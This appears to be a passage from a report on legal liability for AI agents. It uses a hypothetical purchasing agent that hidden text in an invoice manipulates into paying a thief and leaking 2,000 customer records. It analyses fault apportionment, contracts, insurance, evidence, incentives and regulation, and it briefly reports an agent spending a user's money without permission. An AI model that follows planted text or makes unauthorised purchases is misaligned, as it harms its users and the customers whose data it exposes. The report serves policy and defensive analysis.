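The customers can collect at most $1,000,000 in total under any of the rules. In the third row, the jury keeps the distributor's fault at twice the builder's, so the distributor pays two thirds and the builder pays one third. They could end up with the same split under section 14 if both can pay and the court divides the attacker's 70 percent between them in the same ratio.

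Under the first rule, each customer recovers $150 of the $500. The last column matters because a company of the distributor's size may not have $666,667, and its insurer may not cover the loss. In that case, Section 14 and joint liability protect the customers much better than leaving the attacker out of the division does.

Procedural rules can affect how much defendants owe. In Texas, a defendant can ask the court to name an unknown criminal as a responsible third party, whom the court calls "John Doe". In *Mesina v. Walgreen's* (2015), a store tried to do this with an unidentified assailant. The court explained that a finding of fault does not make such a person liable. The percentage of fault assigned to the criminal only reduces what the defendants owe.

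A defendant who blames an unknown criminal must allege the crime within 60 days of its first answer to the lawsuit, and must include everything it then knows that could identify the criminal. Carroll's *Designating an Unknown Person as a Responsible Third Party* describes a 2024 case in which the defendants blamed an unknown person without alleging a crime or giving all the identifying details. The Dallas Court of Appeals threw out the designation and refused to let them try again.

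Such a mistake could be very expensive for the distributor. Its share is 20 percent, or $200,000, when the attacker is included, but rises to about 67 percent when the attacker is left out. That is above the 50 percent threshold, so the distributor becomes liable for the whole $1,000,000. It could then claim the builder's third from the builder, unless the builder had already settled. If the builder had settled for $50,000, it would be protected from contribution claims, and the customers could pursue the distributor for the remaining $950,000.

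Leaving the attacker out would also hurt the distributor if it sued for its own $40,000. If a Texas jury applied these percentages to a negligence claim and counted the attacker, the builder would owe the distributor $4,000. If the jury left the attacker out, the distributor would be more than 50 percent responsible and would recover nothing. A claim under the distributor's contract with the builder would avoid this result, because the Texas rules cover only tort and consumer-protection claims.

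### How contracts move the loss afterwards

The jury's percentages determine what each company owes the customers, but the companies may have agreed among themselves to a different split. Jimerson Firm's *When Your Vendor Has A Data Breach* (2026) notes that the defendant in a data-breach class action is often the business that collected the data, not the hacked vendor. The distributor would be in that position, and its contract with the builder would largely determine how much it could recover.

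Four kinds of terms matter most:

- A disclaimer denies responsibility for certain outcomes. In IMDA's example of Alice, the provider's terms include the line "Users remain responsible for actions by the agent".
- A cap limits the total damages one party can claim from the other. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 and Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 both set the cap, with exceptions, at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. A builder that had paid $60,000 for access to a model could recover no more than that from the developer under such a cap.
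- An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. OpenAI's 2023 terms required business customers to cover outsiders' claims arising from the applications they built. If the purchasing agent ran on OpenAI's model, the builder would have had to reimburse OpenAI for such a claim.
- A ban on risky use makes the customer break the contract if it does something dangerous, such as connecting personal records to the agent.

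An indemnity can shift the loss that a trial assigned to one company onto another. Suppose the attacker is left out, the builder pays the customers $333,333, and the distributor had promised to indemnify the builder against all claims arising from the distributor's use of the agent. The distributor would then bear the full $1,000,000. Texas law expressly lets such a promise override its rules on contribution, but Texas courts enforce an indemnity for a company's own negligence only if the contract explicitly covers that negligence.

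A ban on risky use could also let the builder argue to the jury that the distributor knew the danger and ignored it, which should increase the distributor's percentage. The argument would be weak if the builder's own setup screen offered to connect the customer records.

The customers never agreed to the contract between the distributor and the builder, so they can't enforce its promises, and it doesn't limit their right to sue either company. They can therefore collect from the builder first and leave it to seek reimbursement from the distributor. If the distributor is bankrupt, its promise to indemnify the builder is worthless and the builder bears the loss.

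Contract terms may still indirectly affect people who are not party to the contract. IMDA's working group noted that a disclaimer can affect whether a company owed a duty of care, or how far that duty extends. That seems fair to a user who could have read the disclaimer, but much less fair to the customers, who may not have known the agent existed.

Some members also worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the end user with the whole risk. They asked whether a company should be able to avoid liability for a bad outcome merely by warning that it might happen. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act already restricts some disclaimers, and the group left further limits for later study.

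Contracts can also reduce losses. IMDA gives the example of a company whose staff review its agent's purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. An honest supplier might accept this term, but the term would not help if the agent paid a thief.

### What insurance covers

The customers may recover little of a company's share of the damages unless an insurer pays it. General liability policies, which most businesses have, mainly cover physical injury, property damage and a few wrongs such as defamation. They would usually not cover the invoice losses, whether or not an AI agent was involved.

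In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. An insurer that adds them could refuse to pay when a manipulated agent unlocks a door and an intruder injures someone. The victim could then be left with a good product liability claim against a small builder that cannot pay it.

Cyber insurance may cover the distributor's liability for leaked records, and professional liability insurance may cover the builder's faulty software. The $40,000 invoice loss would fall under crime insurance, if anything, and courts have disagreed about similar thefts. In *Medidata Solutions v. Federal Insurance* (2018), employees wired about $4.8 million after receiving emails that appeared to come from the company's president, and the Second Circuit held that the company's computer fraud insurance covered the loss.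 In *Apache v. Great American Insurance* (2016), the Fifth Circuit denied coverage for payments to a fake supplier because the fraudulent email was only incidental to transfers that employees had authorised.

The distributor could argue that its claim is stronger than Medidata's, because the hidden text worked directly on software and no employee decided to pay. The insurer could answer, as the bank could, that the distributor had authorised the agent to make payments. An insurer that pays can usually take over the distributor's claim against the builder, subject to any cap in the contract between the distributor and the builder.

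In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) suggests spreading part of the cost of harm through compulsory insurance or public subsidies. Some AI agents benefit people who never pay for them, as self-driving cars do if they reduce accidents, so making developers and deployers bear all the harm could discourage useful agents. This argument is weaker for a purchasing agent, whose benefits go mostly to the distributor that saves on staff and the builder that charges for the agent.

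### How to set the shares

The law gives little guidance to a jury that has to set each party's percentage of responsibility. IMDA's working group thought responsibility should generally follow each party's control, access to information and closeness to end users. It also considered who benefits from the agent and who could afford to pay.

The fact that each party controls a different layer of the system is a reason to divide the work by layer. Some members of the group would expect model developers to deal with general weaknesses, such as vulnerability to hostile prompts, because they can't anticipate every use of a model, and deployers to deal with the dangers of their own use. In the invoice case, the developer would answer for how easily text can manipulate its model, and the distributor would answer for giving an agent that reads strangers' email access to its customer records.

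Other members replied that developers have the most control over their models, and should therefore build in strong protections and give the other companies enough information to handle the remaining risks. The case for sharing information is persuasive, because only the developer knows how its model performed in unpublished tests. Control is a weaker reason to assign developers a large share of the loss, because no known training removes a model's vulnerability to manipulation, and a developer that has given clear warning of it has done much of what it can.

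If liability follows control, the two losses would also be divided differently. The distributor should probably bear most of the $1,000,000 because it could have protected the customer records in about an hour. The builder was better placed to stop an invoice from changing the payee, so it should probably bear most of the $40,000. A single set of percentages for the whole attack would hide this difference. Texas juries could avoid that because they decide percentages separately for each cause of action.

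Because outside victims can't avoid the harm, Herbosch proposes giving them a claim against both the developer and the deployer. The developer would be strictly liable, except for harm that results from a deployer's informed choice and for agents that greatly benefit others. The deployer would be liable only for negligence, but the law would expect more care from it as it learned more about the agent's limits. On this view, a distributor that had read a clear warning about hidden text would bear more of the loss than one that had read only that "agents make mistakes".

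Herbosch uses "developer" for everyone who supplies the agent, so this proposal doesn't settle how the model developer and the builder should divide their part. By the same reasoning, the builder's share would increase if the model developer had published its failure rates. But a supplier could then issue dozens of warnings to increase its customers' responsibility. Herbosch says the law shouldn't encourage developers to design agents around the deployer's mistakes when they could make the agents less dangerous.

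Gabison and Xian use principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party delegates work to another that it can't fully observe. They discuss the idea that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party is often the supplier, because users may be unable to recognise a defect or change the software. Suppliers object that they can't predict how customers will use an agent, and so can't estimate the risk they are accepting. Contracts could divide the risk, but only after courts or legislators have made clear who is liable when there is no contract.

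Under the same theory, a company can be at fault for how it delegates work to an agent. Gabison and Xian would extend the rules on careless hiring and supervision to AI agents and require closer supervision for riskier tasks. A distributor that never asked how the agent handled text from strangers would have selected it carelessly, and one that ignored an unusual outgoing email with 2,000 records would have supervised it carelessly.

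Benefit and ability to pay are weaker reasons for assigning fault. The model developer may be far richer than the distributor, but its wealth doesn't show that it caused the leak. Ability to pay is more useful for deciding who pays first. IMDA's group discussed a strict liability scheme in which one company, chosen for its resources or closeness to the victim, would compensate the victim at once and then seek contributions from the others. The customers would avoid a long technical dispute, but the company that paid them would still face one. The group didn't agree on whether to adopt strict liability or which company should pay first.

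### Who holds the evidence

All these ways of dividing the loss depend on someone being able to find out what happened. The evidence is usually spread among several parties. The distributor has the original email and its own bank records. If the builder runs the software that coordinates the agent's steps, it has the agent's instructions and a record of each tool call. If the model developer ran the model on its own servers, it may have the model's inputs and outputs, at least for a time. The customers have only evidence of the fraud against them.

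The invoice and the record of tool calls are better evidence than the model's written reasoning. They show that the hidden text reached the model and what the agent did next, and an expert can run the same invoice through the agent again. The written reasoning may appear to explain why the agent paid, but IMDA cautions that such reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how a model reached its decision.

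Defendants also need the logs, because without the hidden text a jury may conclude that the agent simply failed. A Texas court can remove a "John Doe" from the case if there is no evidence that the person was responsible. The thief's bank account and the email that carried the records would be some evidence of a crime, but wouldn't show how the attacker took over the agent. A builder with poor records could therefore lose the benefit of the attacker's 70 percent share.

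If nobody can reconstruct the attack, the claimant ordinarily loses, because the claimant has to prove carelessness and causation. Courts and legislators have several ways to soften that rule:

- A court may infer carelessness from the accident itself if such accidents don't normally happen without it. Gabison and Xian think judges might do this with opaque systems, and note that it could turn negligence into something close to strict liability. The inference is hard to justify for the model developer, since even a carefully trained model sometimes follows planted text.
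- A court may hold several careless companies jointly liable if it can't separate their contributions. Gabison and Xian expect this to appeal to judges who want to avoid a battle of experts. It helps the customers only after they have shown that each company was careless.
- A court may compensate a claimant for a lost chance of avoiding the harm. In the earlier example, where better training would have cut an attack's success rate from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, the developer could owe 40 percent of the loss instead of nothing. Herbosch notes that courts mostly confine this approach to medical malpractice.
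- A statute could require companies to keep records, and presume fault if they don't. IMDA's group suggested studying such presumptions, especially for end users and outside victims. Herbosch similarly favours shifting the burden of proof, or treating the keeping of logs as part of reasonable care.

American courts can already punish a party that destroys evidence, but the rule for electronic records is narrow. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost data was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data. The duty to preserve records also begins only when a party should expect a lawsuit. A builder that automatically deletes its logs after 30 days would usually face no penalty if the customers discovered the fraud after 60 days.

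A duty to keep logs would therefore help the customers more than harsher penalties for destroying logs. The duty would work best if it applied to the company that runs the agent's software, because that company can record what the agent read and did in one place. The distributor could get the same evidence through a contract that requires the builder to keep the logs for a fixed period and hand them over after a loss.

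## Which rule gives companies a reason to build safer agents

The distributor and the builder have a financial reason to protect customer records if they expect to pay for a leak, but little reason if they expect the attacker's crime to excuse them. Economists therefore judge a liability rule largely by the precautions it leads people to take. Before the 1960s, according to *The Costs of Accidents: A Reassessment*, the only economic question about accidents that seemed relevant was how best to compensate the victims.

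### The Hand formula

In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a pier in New York harbour after men from a tug had adjusted the mooring lines. One, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the man in charge had gone ashore the evening before. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

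Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the seriousness of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out the precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula, and courts seldom have reliable ones. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour, where hurried crews might well mishandle the lines, the barge should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

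For a purchasing agent, the Hand formula compares the cost of a safeguard (B) with the yearly chance that planted text causes a loss (P) multiplied by the size of that loss (L). As the Third Circuit reads it, the FTC's unfairness test involves much the same comparison. A court should apply the formula to each extra precaution separately, as with the supplier register and the data rule.

### The cheapest cost avoider

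The cheapest cost avoider is the party that could have avoided a loss at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposes that courts decide only who was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. This spares courts from making the comparison themselves. The party they choose pays whether or not it was careless, and works out for itself which precautions are worth buying.

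The test can make one company liable even when another had a cheaper precaution. The distributor could have cut off the agent's access to customer records at almost no cost, but the builder knew more about the danger and could have shipped the agent with that access switched off. A court might reasonably decide that the builder was better placed to make the decision.

The economist Steven Shavell points out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that the search for a single cheapest avoider assumes that either party could have prevented the accident alone. Often both should take precautions. In the invoice case, only the builder can redesign how the agent chooses a payee, and only the distributor knows which records its agent needs.

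### Negligence and strict liability

A company pays for harm under negligence only if it took too little care, but under strict liability it pays for all the harm it causes. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) begins with accidents that only the injurer can prevent, which describes the customers' position well.

In that case both strict liability and negligence can produce the right amount of care. A strictly liable company pays for its precautions and for the remaining harm, so it chooses the precautions that make the total smallest. Under a negligence rule, a company meets the legal standard because that is cheaper than falling short and paying for the harm. But negligence produces the right amount of care only if the court sets the right standard, and to do that the court has to know how much each precaution costs and how much risk it removes. Under strict liability, the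 court only has to measure the harm.

Negligence and strict liability lead to different amounts of risky activity. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers will hit some pedestrians however carefully they drive. Under negligence, careful drivers don't pay for these accidents, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of the injuries and demand falls. Similarly, an agent's price leaves out the cost of harm that remains after reasonable precautions, unless someone in the supply chain has to pay for it.

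### An invented company with three options

Suppose a company's agent could cause other people a $1,000,000 loss in any year, and the company can choose between a filter, an architectural safeguard and doing nothing. The chances of this loss given below are illustrative, and are much higher than the 1 in 1,000 used earlier so that the differences between the rules are easy to see.

| Option | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of the loss | Expected loss to others | Total cost to society |
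|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $0 | 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Filter | $5,000 | 3% | $30,000 | $35,000 |
| Architectural safeguard | $20,000 | 0.5% | $5,000 | $25,000 |

Society does best with the architectural safeguard. Compared with the filter, it costs an extra $15,000 and prevents an extra $25,000 of expected loss, so under the Hand formula it would be careless to stop at the filter. The company, however, looks only at its own costs:

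| Rule | Its cost with no safeguard | With the filter | With the architecture | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's crime always ends liability | $0 | $5,000 | $20,000 | Nothing |
| Negligence, and the standard is a filter | $50,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | Filter |
| Negligence, and the standard is the architecture | $50,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 | Architecture |
| Strict liability | $50,000 | $35,000 | $25,000 | Architecture |

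If the attacker's crime always excuses the company, the company buys no safeguards, and society is $25,000 a year worse off than it could be. This is the economic case against treating a foreseeable crime as a superseding cause.

How well a negligence rule works depends on the standard of care judges apply. If they accept a filter because most companies use one, this company will buy a filter and have no reason to go further. If they require the architecture, the company will buy the same safeguard as under strict liability. The victims will then bear the remaining expected loss of $5,000, which the company would bear under strict liability.

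### When only some losses lead to payment

So far this section has assumed that the company pays whenever the law says it should. In practice, the victims may never learn where thieves got their data, or the builder may have deleted the logs. The loss may also be too small to justify a lawsuit. In Shavell's example, an accident costs the victim $100, a lawsuit would cost $200, and a $1 precaution would have cut the chance of the accident from 100 percent to 1 percent. The victim won't sue, so nobody takes the precaution. A customer who has lost $500 is in a similar position unless a class action is possible.

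If only 55 percent of losses lead to payment, the company's expected costs become:

| Rule | No safeguard | Filter | Architecture | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $27,500 | $21,500 | $22,750 | Filter |
| Negligence, and the standard is the architecture | $27,500 | $21,500 | $20,000 | Architecture |

Negligence gives companies a stronger incentive here because a company that meets the standard owes nothing. Buying the architecture saves it the $16,500 it would expect to pay with a filter. Under strict liability, it would still expect to pay $2,750 with the architecture, which is enough to make the filter cheaper overall.

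This advantage is narrow. With these numbers, companies choose the architecture under strict liability if they pay for more than 60 percent of losses, and under negligence if they pay for more than 50 percent. The table also assumes that they pay for the same share of losses under both rules, although claimants will probably lose more cases if they must prove carelessness. If companies paid for 65 percent of losses under strict liability but only 45 percent under negligence, they would choose the architecture under strict liability and the filter under negligence.

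How courts treat the attacker's share of the fault can matter more than which of the two rules they apply. A company that pays only its own share of the damages buys a filter under either rule if the jury assigns the attacker 70 percent of the fault, but buys nothing if the attacker's share is 97 percent, as in the Indianapolis motel case. Section 14 of the Restatement's apportionment rules restores most of the incentive by making the company pay the attacker's share as well.

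Courts could instead increase the damages in the cases that claimants win. Shavell shows that a company has the right incentive when damages equal the harm divided by the chance that it will have to pay. Here the company would owe about $1,818,000 after each successful claim. Shavell limits the argument to injurers who often escape liability, because extra damages otherwise cause too much caution. American courts also usually reserve extra damages for conduct much worse than buying the wrong safeguard.

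### When the builder can install the safeguard more cheaply

The hypothetical company pays $20,000 a year for its own architecture. Suppose a builder supplies 100 such companies and could include the same architecture in its product for $400,000 a year plus $1,000 per customer. This would cost $5,000 per customer and reduce the total cost to society from $25,000 to $10,000 per company. With 21 or fewer customers, it would be cheaper for each company to install its own.

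If the law made only deployers pay damages, well-informed deployers would still buy the safeguard, because paying the builder an extra $5,000 would cut each one's expected liability from $50,000 to $5,000. But if deployers believed the risk was a tenth of its true size, each would expect to pay $5,000 in damages with the unprotected agent and $5,500 in total with the protected one ($500 in damages plus the extra $5,000 in price). They would buy the unprotected agent, and the builder would have no buyers for the safeguard.

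Shavell argues that if diners can't tell which restaurants are likely to give them food poisoning, a clean restaurant can't charge more than a dirty one, so without liability no restaurant has a reason to be clean. If diners also misjudge the average risk, he argues, only strict liability leads them to buy the right number of meals, because the price then includes the cost of the illness. Deployers are in much the same position as diners, because few of them can test how an agent handles hidden text.

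So the builder should pay for failures of design. Because the architecture costs the builder less than it would cost a deployer, the builder's incentive is also much harder to weaken. Under strict liability, this builder would choose the architecture over even a free filter as long as more than 20 percent of losses led to payment, while a deployer installing its own architecture would need more than 60 percent.

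If the builder paid for everything, the distributor would have no reason to spend an hour restricting access to its records. Splitting each loss automatically also weakens the incentive to take care. Shavell shows that when injurers act independently and strict liability divides the harm among them, each takes too little care because it bears only part of the harm. In the original model, a company that expects to bear half of every loss buys the filter. Under negligence, a company that alone falls short of its standard pays for the whole loss, so each company has a strong reason to meet its own standard. This favours separate standards for the builder and the deployer over fixed shares.

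The model developer needs a different rule, because claimants can rarely prove that better training would have stopped a particular attack. Shavell notes that a defendant has no reason to reduce a risk if it knows the probability that it caused the harm will never exceed 50 percent. He shows that liability in proportion to the probability of causation can correct this. The developer in the earlier example, whose poor training raised an attack's success rate from 0.6 to 1 percent, would owe 40 percent of a $1,000,000 loss. Its expected payment would be $4,000 per attack, which equals the extra expected harm from the poor training. A court would need reliable success rates to calculate the developer's share.

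### When courts make mistakes

If a court sets the standard too low, companies install the filter, as the model has already shown. A standard that is slightly too high leads them to comply and waste money. Suppose the court demands a more elaborate design that costs $24,000 and lowers the yearly chance of the loss only from 0.5 to 0.45 percent. The company buys it because the ordinary architecture would cost $25,000 including damages, and the total cost to society, including expected losses, rises to $28,500. A demand for a $40,000 design would do less harm, because the company would ignore it, install the ordinary architecture and pay for any losses.

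Companies may also not know what a court will require. Shavell concludes that this usually makes them take too much care, since a little extra protection can save them from a large judgment. For agents, they might add more filters, needless approval requests and long written policies. An architectural standard makes this less likely, because an expert can check fairly easily whether text in an invoice can change the payee.

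Hindsight creates a similar problem. A jury that has just heard how 2,000 people lost their money may doubt that the company took reasonable care, even if the company had reduced the risk to 0.5 percent. If juries always blamed companies that had met the standard, negligence would become strict liability. The company would still buy the architecture if every loss led to payment. If only 55 percent of losses did, it would buy the architecture only if juries wrongly blamed compliant companies in fewer than about 55 percent of cases.

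Some precautions are hard for a court to see, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, which is Shavell's example. For a builder, these might include how closely it follows new research or how quickly its engineers look into an odd payment. Strict liability gives the builder a reason to take such precautions even when nobody can prove whether it did, which negligence law can't do.

### Companies that cannot pay

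A company can't lose more than it owns. If the invented company has assets of $300,000 and no insurance, it buys the filter under either rule. If it has only $200,000, doing nothing costs it an expected $10,000 a year and the filter costs it $11,000, so it doesn't buy the filter. The most dangerous agents might therefore come from small builders with few assets.

One remedy Shavell discusses is a law requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets, but this also keeps out small companies whose products are worth the risk. Another is compulsory liability insurance, which works well if the insurer can see what precautions the company takes. If the premium were $50,000 without a safeguard, $30,000 with the filter and $5,000 with the architecture, even the company with $200,000 would choose the architecture. If the insurer can't tell the difference and charges every company the same, buying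 a safeguard doesn't lower the premium, and compulsory insurance could make matters worse.

A tax equal to the expected harm has the same effect as a premium set by a well-informed insurer. A small company can pay $5,000 every year even though it could never pay $1,000,000 at once. But the government would have to estimate the risk of each design, and there is very little data on real losses from manipulated agents.

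The law can also hold a richer company liable for harm caused by a poorer one that it can influence. Shavell calls companies that can withhold a necessary service "gatekeepers" and gives the example of a lender that refuses to fund a dangerous business. A model developer could refuse to serve builders whose agents can make payments in response to strangers' emails without any check. This power to refuse might be a better reason to make developers pay than their wealth alone, but only developers that run their models as a service have it. Making them liable would add a defendant to every lawsuit and might lead them to turn away small builders in general.

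### Useful agents and careful users

Suppose the agent saves the invented company $22,000 a year. If a negligence rule requires the architecture, the company spends $20,000 on it, keeps $2,000 and runs the agent. The victims bear an expected $5,000 in losses, so society is $3,000 worse off. Only strict liability produces the better result on these figures, because a company that also had to pay for the victims' losses would not run the agent.

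Benefits to outsiders can reverse that conclusion. If suppliers gain $5,000 because the agent pays them sooner, the agent is worth having, but strict liability would still keep the company from using it. Lowering the company's liability would correct this, but Herbosch admits that it would leave more of the harm with victims who can do nothing to avoid it. A subsidy would not shift harm onto victims, but it would require measuring the benefit to outsiders.

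A company should not escape liability just because its agent makes fewer mistakes than a human clerk. Herbosch argues that the law should compare an agent's performance with the best that developers could reasonably achieve, because they would otherwise have no reason to improve it further.

The case for leaving some of the loss with the deployer is stronger when the deployer itself is harmed, as with the distributor's $40,000 loss. The distributor chose to use the agent and set the $50,000 limit. Herbosch notes that deployers who bear their own losses will think harder about when to rely on an agent, and that well-informed buyers would push developers to make better ones. But he doubts that developers can fully inform buyers about a system whose behaviour they can't predict.

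Courts can preserve the user's incentive to be careful by reducing or refusing damages when the user was careless. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on care and harm can make both sides engage in their activities to the right extent, because that would require each side to bear the entire loss. A lawmaker therefore has to decide whose conduct matters more. That decision is easy in the case of the 2,000 customers, because they could hardly have reduced the risk by buying less from the distributor.

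Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a claimant who is even 1 percent at fault recovers nothing. In those places, the defence could defeat the whole claim of a user who overlooked one setting. Builders who expect most users to overlook something then have little reason to protect them.

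### Evidence from chip cards and data breaches

The model assumes that companies know the risks and respond to them. Critics have long argued that tort law changes behaviour much less than economists suppose, so it helps to look at what happened when the rules for similar losses changed.

In October 2015, the American card networks changed who pays when a thief uses a counterfeit card in a shop. Until then, the bank that had issued the card usually bore the loss. Under the new rule, the loss moved to the shop's side if the card had a chip and the shop had no chip reader. The bank still paid if it had not issued a chip card. This was close to a negligence rule that judges care by how a system is built, because the side that had not installed the safeguard paid.

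Visa reported that at shops with chip readers, counterfeit fraud was 76 percent lower in December 2018 than in September 2015. This is good evidence that chips work but weaker evidence about the liability rule, because the comparison covers only shops that had upgraded, has no control group, and includes some shops that would have installed readers anyway. According to the Federal Reserve's payments study, in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Some of that increase came from the growth of online shopping, but thieves probably also switched to remote payments, which chips didn't protect.

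The card networks had advantages that a court dealing with AI agents would lack. They could see from the payment data whether a shop had used a chip reader, they already had contracts with everyone involved, and they could move the money without a lawsuit. In the model's terms, nearly every counterfeit loss they knew about led to payment. A similar rule could work for purchases by AI agents on card networks, but it would be harder to apply to leaked records. Attackers would probably also switch to methods the required safeguard didn't cover, such as changing the supplier register by telephone.

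American states adopted laws at different times that require companies to tell people about data breaches, so researchers can compare states with and without such a law. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti did this in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), using identity theft reports to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

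The design is stronger than Visa's comparison, but the result is weak evidence about liability for manipulated agents, because a disclosure law makes a company announce a breach, not pay for the harm. Part of the effect may also have come from people freezing their credit after a warning rather than from better security. In a 2019 working paper, Raviv Murciano-Goroff examined companies' precautions more directly, by checking how up to date their web server software was, and found that disclosure laws had only a modest effect.

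A study by Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti of about 230 federal lawsuits over data breaches from 2000 to 2010 suggests one reason companies might respond weakly to liability. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times greater when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. Offering inexpensive credit monitoring after a breach may therefore reduce a company's legal risk more than an expensive safeguard before it, although the study can't establish that the offers prevented lawsuits.

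In 2016 Romanosky estimated from about 12,000 cyber incidents that a typical one cost the company less than $200,000, or about 0.4 percent of its yearly revenue. That figure covers the company's own costs and leaves out most of the harm to other people. If attacks on agents follow the same pattern, companies will rationally spend too little on preventing them unless courts or legislators make companies pay more for the harm to victims. There still seems to be little direct evidence of how much liability for a breach changes a company's security spending.

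### Safe harbours for verified designs

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. Haykel describes two bills from 2025 that would create one. California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use their systems, provided the developers published detailed documentation. Both bills would have little effect in the invoice case, because the customers lost only money and no licensed professional has to be involved.

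A safe harbour for agents could require an outside tester to confirm that the agent has a particular architecture, such as one in which text in an invoice can't change the payee. Unlike Ohio's defence for companies with a written security programme, it would reward companies for limiting what an attacker can do. In the model, it works like negligence with the architecture as the standard of care, and companies don't have to guess what a court will require.

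Haykel warns that private certifiers need paying clients and might compete by being lenient. He also warns that new AI capabilities could make an audit obsolete within weeks or months, and he doubts that the science is mature enough. OpenAI had approved its agent Operator for limited release with safeguards against unapproved purchases, but the agent still spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission.

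The model shows the danger of a standard that is never updated. Suppose new attacks raise the architecture's yearly failure rate from 0.5 to 2 percent unless the company spends $3,000 a year on updates. A strictly liable company buys the updates because they cut its total cost from $40,000 to $28,000. A company with a permanent certificate owes nothing either way, so it skips the updates and saves the $3,000. Certificates should therefore expire quickly, and lapse if the company ignores a published attack.

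A narrower shield would avoid some of these problems. Haykel suggests that a certificate might cap damages, or protect the developer only against claims from customers that have contracts with it. The second version suits the invoice case, because the distributor could have negotiated terms covering its $40,000, while the distributor's 2,000 customers had no chance to negotiate.

A cap would even strengthen the incentive if it applied only to companies certified as having installed the architecture. With strict liability, a 55 percent payment rate and a $500,000 cap for certified companies, the architecture would cost the invented company $21,375, slightly less than the filter. But the victims of a certified company could lose up to half of their compensation.

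### Strict liability, required insurance and no-fault funds

Strict liability for builders would remove the argument over what counts as reasonable care. A 2019 Cato Institute article similarly proposed making carmakers responsible for accidents involving their vehicles, including ones that people drive. It argues that the present system requires courts and drivers to weigh costs and benefits they aren't equipped to judge, and that manufacturers are in the best position to reduce the risk and insure against it. The comparison between carmakers and agent builders is reasonable for an agent's design, but weaker for the data and permissions that deployers give it.

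American courts would probably need a statute to impose strict liability here. They generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as using explosives. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts are wrong to require that the activity be uncommon. Without that requirement, the spread of AI agents would no longer count against strict liability, but claimants would still have to persuade a court that paying invoices with software is dangerous. Critics would also repeat that builders should not become insurers against every theft. A statute could meet that objection by covering only losses that planted text causes through the agent and excluding fraud that would have fooled a careful clerk.

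Mandatory insurance would help people harmed by small builders' agents, provided the policies did not exclude harm from AI. Insurers could check an architecture more easily than a model's resistance to attack, so they might charge less for agents with enforced limits. But they have few past losses to base prices on. They may also worry that one new attack could work on thousands of copies of an agent and produce many claims in the same week.

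A no-fault fund pays victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Haykel cites the American fund for vaccine injuries, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. For agents, he suggests starting with a trial that covers unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. The distributor's customers might then get their $500 each without hiring a lawyer, if the fund covered leaked data as well as unauthorised transactions.

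Whether the fund makes agents safer depends on how it raises its money. If every company pays the same levy, the invented company buys no safeguard, just as it would buy none if the attacker's crime excused it from liability. If participation is voluntary, Haykel expects the safest companies to leave so that they don't subsidise the others. A fund could avoid both problems by making participation compulsory and charging more for riskier designs. It could also follow the federal oil spill fund, which can compensate victims first and then recover the money from the polluter.

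### Verification gates as a legal duty

Legislators could also directly require verification gates, which are checks run outside the model that an agent must pass before it takes a risky action. For example, a statute might prohibit companies from letting an agent pay a new account or send personal data outside the company until ordinary software has checked the action against fixed rules or a person has approved it.

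Yao proposes something similar through the courts. Developers would have to meet a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which includes verifying the limits on an agent's task, checking its plans against reality while it runs and keeping logs that courts can use. The standard suits the Davos sponsorship case, where the agent took on a large commitment that its user had never seen. In the invoice case, a confirmation that passed through the manipulated model would not be enough to meet the standard.

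A legal duty can work where liability fails. A regulator can fine a small builder for a missing gate before anyone loses money, and the fine can be small enough for the builder to pay. With a specific rule, engineers also know what to build. But regulators know too little about risks and what it costs to reduce them, as Shavell notes of safety regulation in general. A gate that barely hinders a purchasing agent might make a general office assistant useless, and attackers would look for actions that the statute does not list.

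A less rigid version would change only the burden of proof. Haykel suggests that once a victim shows an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the court should presume the developer is liable unless the developer proves it had reasonable safeguards. If the missing practice were a gate on payments to new accounts, the developer could still explain why its agent needed a different design. The victim would no longer have to reconstruct how the AI model worked, so more losses would lead to payment. In the model, raising the payment rate from 55 to 65 percent is enough to make a strictly liable company choose the architecture over the filter.
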